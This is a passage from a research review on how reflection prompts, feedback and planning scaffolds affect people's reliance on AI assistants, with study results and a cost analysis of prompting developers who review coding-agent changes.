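Hutchison and colleagues used the checks only as a measure. They suggest that future tools could tell students how they did on the checks, which might make them more attentive. In a professional's project, the tool would also have to remove any planted line that the developer accepted, or the check could introduce a bug.

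### Feedback on one's own use of AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether feedback changes how people use an assistant. The study didn't involve code. Its 704 participants, all adults in the UK, practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and full answers only on request.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for general guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the message and this scoring.

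| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50%. Both effects were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but the 95% intervals just reached or included no effect, so the evidence is moderate. The reward had no significant effect on either outcome, but it made people use the assistant less overall, including for help that might have taught them something.

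The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback changed people's control but did not detectably improve their monitoring, as measured by how well they predicted their test scores and told their right answers from their wrong ones.

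A coding tool could similarly tell a developer, "You merged your last eight changes without running them." The developer might then check more often, even if they still couldn't tell which change was faulty. Whether those checks found anything would depend on the developer's choice of tests, which an experiment about fractions can't measure.

### Planning help, required or optional

Reflection can also come before the tool produces anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 knowledge workers write two workplace briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half used panels that asked about their reader and goal, then offered ways to divide up the task. The options depended on each person's request. Nobody had the panels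 for the second brief.

| | Group with panels for the first brief | Group that never had panels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Workload for the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Minutes on the second brief | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Workload for the second brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for the second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |

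A language model rated the briefs from the panel group as slightly better, by 0.09 points on a four-point scale for the first brief and 0.07 for the second. Human raters saw gains of more than 0.4 points in a sample of 107 briefs, but they could see the formatting, which the researchers had removed for the model. People who had used the panels were also more likely to remember their topics three days later, though only 159 participants answered that survey. But the panel group rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it.

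The most encouraging result for developers is that people kept writing better prompts after the panels were removed, with almost no extra time spent. A tool might therefore teach people to plan through a few guided tasks and then drop the guidance. But the second brief came in the same session, so the benefit might not last until the following week. Even after using the panels, 37% of people pasted in much of the task description as a prompt for the second brief, compared with 44% of those who hadn't used them. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* describes the same habit among students using an earlier coding tool, many of whom copied the exercise text and accepted the code unchanged.

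Phung and colleagues gave data science students a hint system with buttons under each question for planning, debugging and optimization hints. Students chose which type to request, up to a limit of five hints per question. The system encouraged them to write down their progress or problem before they received a hint, and it didn't give them the solution.

Students engaged most with planning hints. They reread these more often than debugging hints and rated them higher. After a planning hint, they took a median of 14 minutes to request another hint or submit, compared with 7 minutes after a debugging hint. Not all of that time was reflection, because students who are still planning also have more code left to write. Yet students requested only 258 planning hints, compared with 411 debugging hints.

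Students requested just 56 optimization hints, which were meant to help them evaluate and improve a program. Some of these requests came from students who had already solved the question, while others seem to have been mistakes by students who needed debugging help. Students have little reason to keep evaluating a program that already earns full marks. Developers whose tests pass are in a similar position, so they may skip optional prompts to reflect just when the main remaining danger is a defect that the tests missed.

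Other student tools make reflection harder to avoid by withholding the solution. CodeHelp, for example, gives structured hints, and CodeAid can give pseudocode instead of finished code. Maier and colleagues point to research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners. People can also get around the restriction by using another assistant, and professionals who are paid to deliver working software would have even more reason to.

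### What a pause costs

The clearest drawback is the added time. In the second study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students took 1.8 times as long with Lead-and-Reveal as with no exercise, and 2.7 times as long with Trace-and-Predict. A delay that is tolerable for a whole function would be too long for inline completions. Copilot showed about four suggestions a minute in Mozannar and colleagues' study, so a 30-second wait for each would add two minutes of waiting to every minute of work.

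Developers can turn off a feature that annoys them, and even an effective design can't help those who disable it. People's ratings may help predict whether developers will keep using a design, but they are a poor guide to whether it improves their judgement. Kewenig and colleagues cite a writing experiment in which the forcing design that most reduced overreliance on an AI's plans was not the one people found most helpful, so a company that chose its design by popularity could pick a less effective one.

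Developers could also get used to the pauses and start clicking through them without thinking, which would erase the benefit. Buçinca and colleagues scored only 12 questions for each design a participant used, too few to show whether this happens. It might, since people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. A question that requires a written answer would be harder to dismiss by reflex, but people can learn to type the shortest answer the tool accepts.

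Finally, a prompt to reflect adds to the metacognitive demand it is meant to help with. People who used the planning panels felt more rushed and stressed, and found it harder to keep track of their ideas, although they had only one brief to write. A developer supervising three agents has less attention to spare. If a prompt about one agent interrupts the review of another's code, the developer could overlook a problem that such prompts are meant to help catch.

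The added load depends partly on the exercise. Trace-and-Predict raised students' average workload rating from 58.9 to 67.1 out of 100, while Lead-and-Reveal left it almost unchanged at 59.6, although students answered its questions less accurately. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that demanding questions needn't feel burdensome if they help people solve the problem. But workload questionnaires can miss added effort, as White and colleagues' reaction-time test suggests. None of these experiments varied how busy participants already were, so they can't show how busy people must be before a useful pause overloads them.

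### Every change, or only some?

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to help. They didn't test this, but a simple calculation shows why it is appealing. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, five of them faulty, and each prompt takes the developer three minutes and leads them to find half of the faults they would otherwise have missed. Prompting the developer on every change would take five hours and catch, on average, at most 2.5 more faults. All but 15 minutes of that time would be spent on changes that have no fault.

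| When the prompt appears | Faulty changes included | Total time | Faults found on average | Minutes per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all 100 changes | 5 | 300 minutes | 2.5 | 120 |
| On 20 changes chosen at random | 1 | 60 minutes | 0.5 | 120 |
| On 20 changes chosen by a good trigger | 3 | 60 minutes | 1.5 | 40 |

If a missed fault wastes an hour, only the good trigger is worth the time. It also prompts developers less often, so they might be slower to start ignoring the prompts. But it doesn't help with the two faulty changes it misses, and developers may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the code is safe.

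**High stakes** are the easiest trigger to set up, because a team can list in advance the code that charges customers, deletes records or controls access. Asking developers to pause there is worthwhile even if the agent rarely makes mistakes, because each mistake does a lot of damage. But the list can miss important decisions that look minor, such as whether back-to-back bookings count as one block.

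A tool can also easily detect weak test coverage by listing the changed lines that no test runs. But this trigger won't fire when a test written by an agent repeats the mistake in the agent's code.

A recent failure is a less clear cue for prompting developers to reflect. It may mean that the agent handles this kind of task poorly, which would justify a closer look at its next change. But limited evidence from *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that developers may already be more alert just after a visible failure, so a prompt might help more after a run of successes.

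None of the experiments in this section compared fixed prompts with triggered ones. The three programming studies all used students, although those in Phung and colleagues' course were 32 years old on average and studying for an online master's degree. Kewenig and colleagues tested a fixed set of panels with working adults, but on writing. Their result is a reason to try planning prompts with professional developers, but it isn't evidence that the prompts would improve software.

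The wording of a prompt to reflect may matter as much as its timing. Nearly all participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked something, but often only in a generic way, so asking "Are you sure?" would lead many developers to do what they already do. It might be better to ask developers for an input that could break the code, or for the requirement the agent is most likely to have misread.
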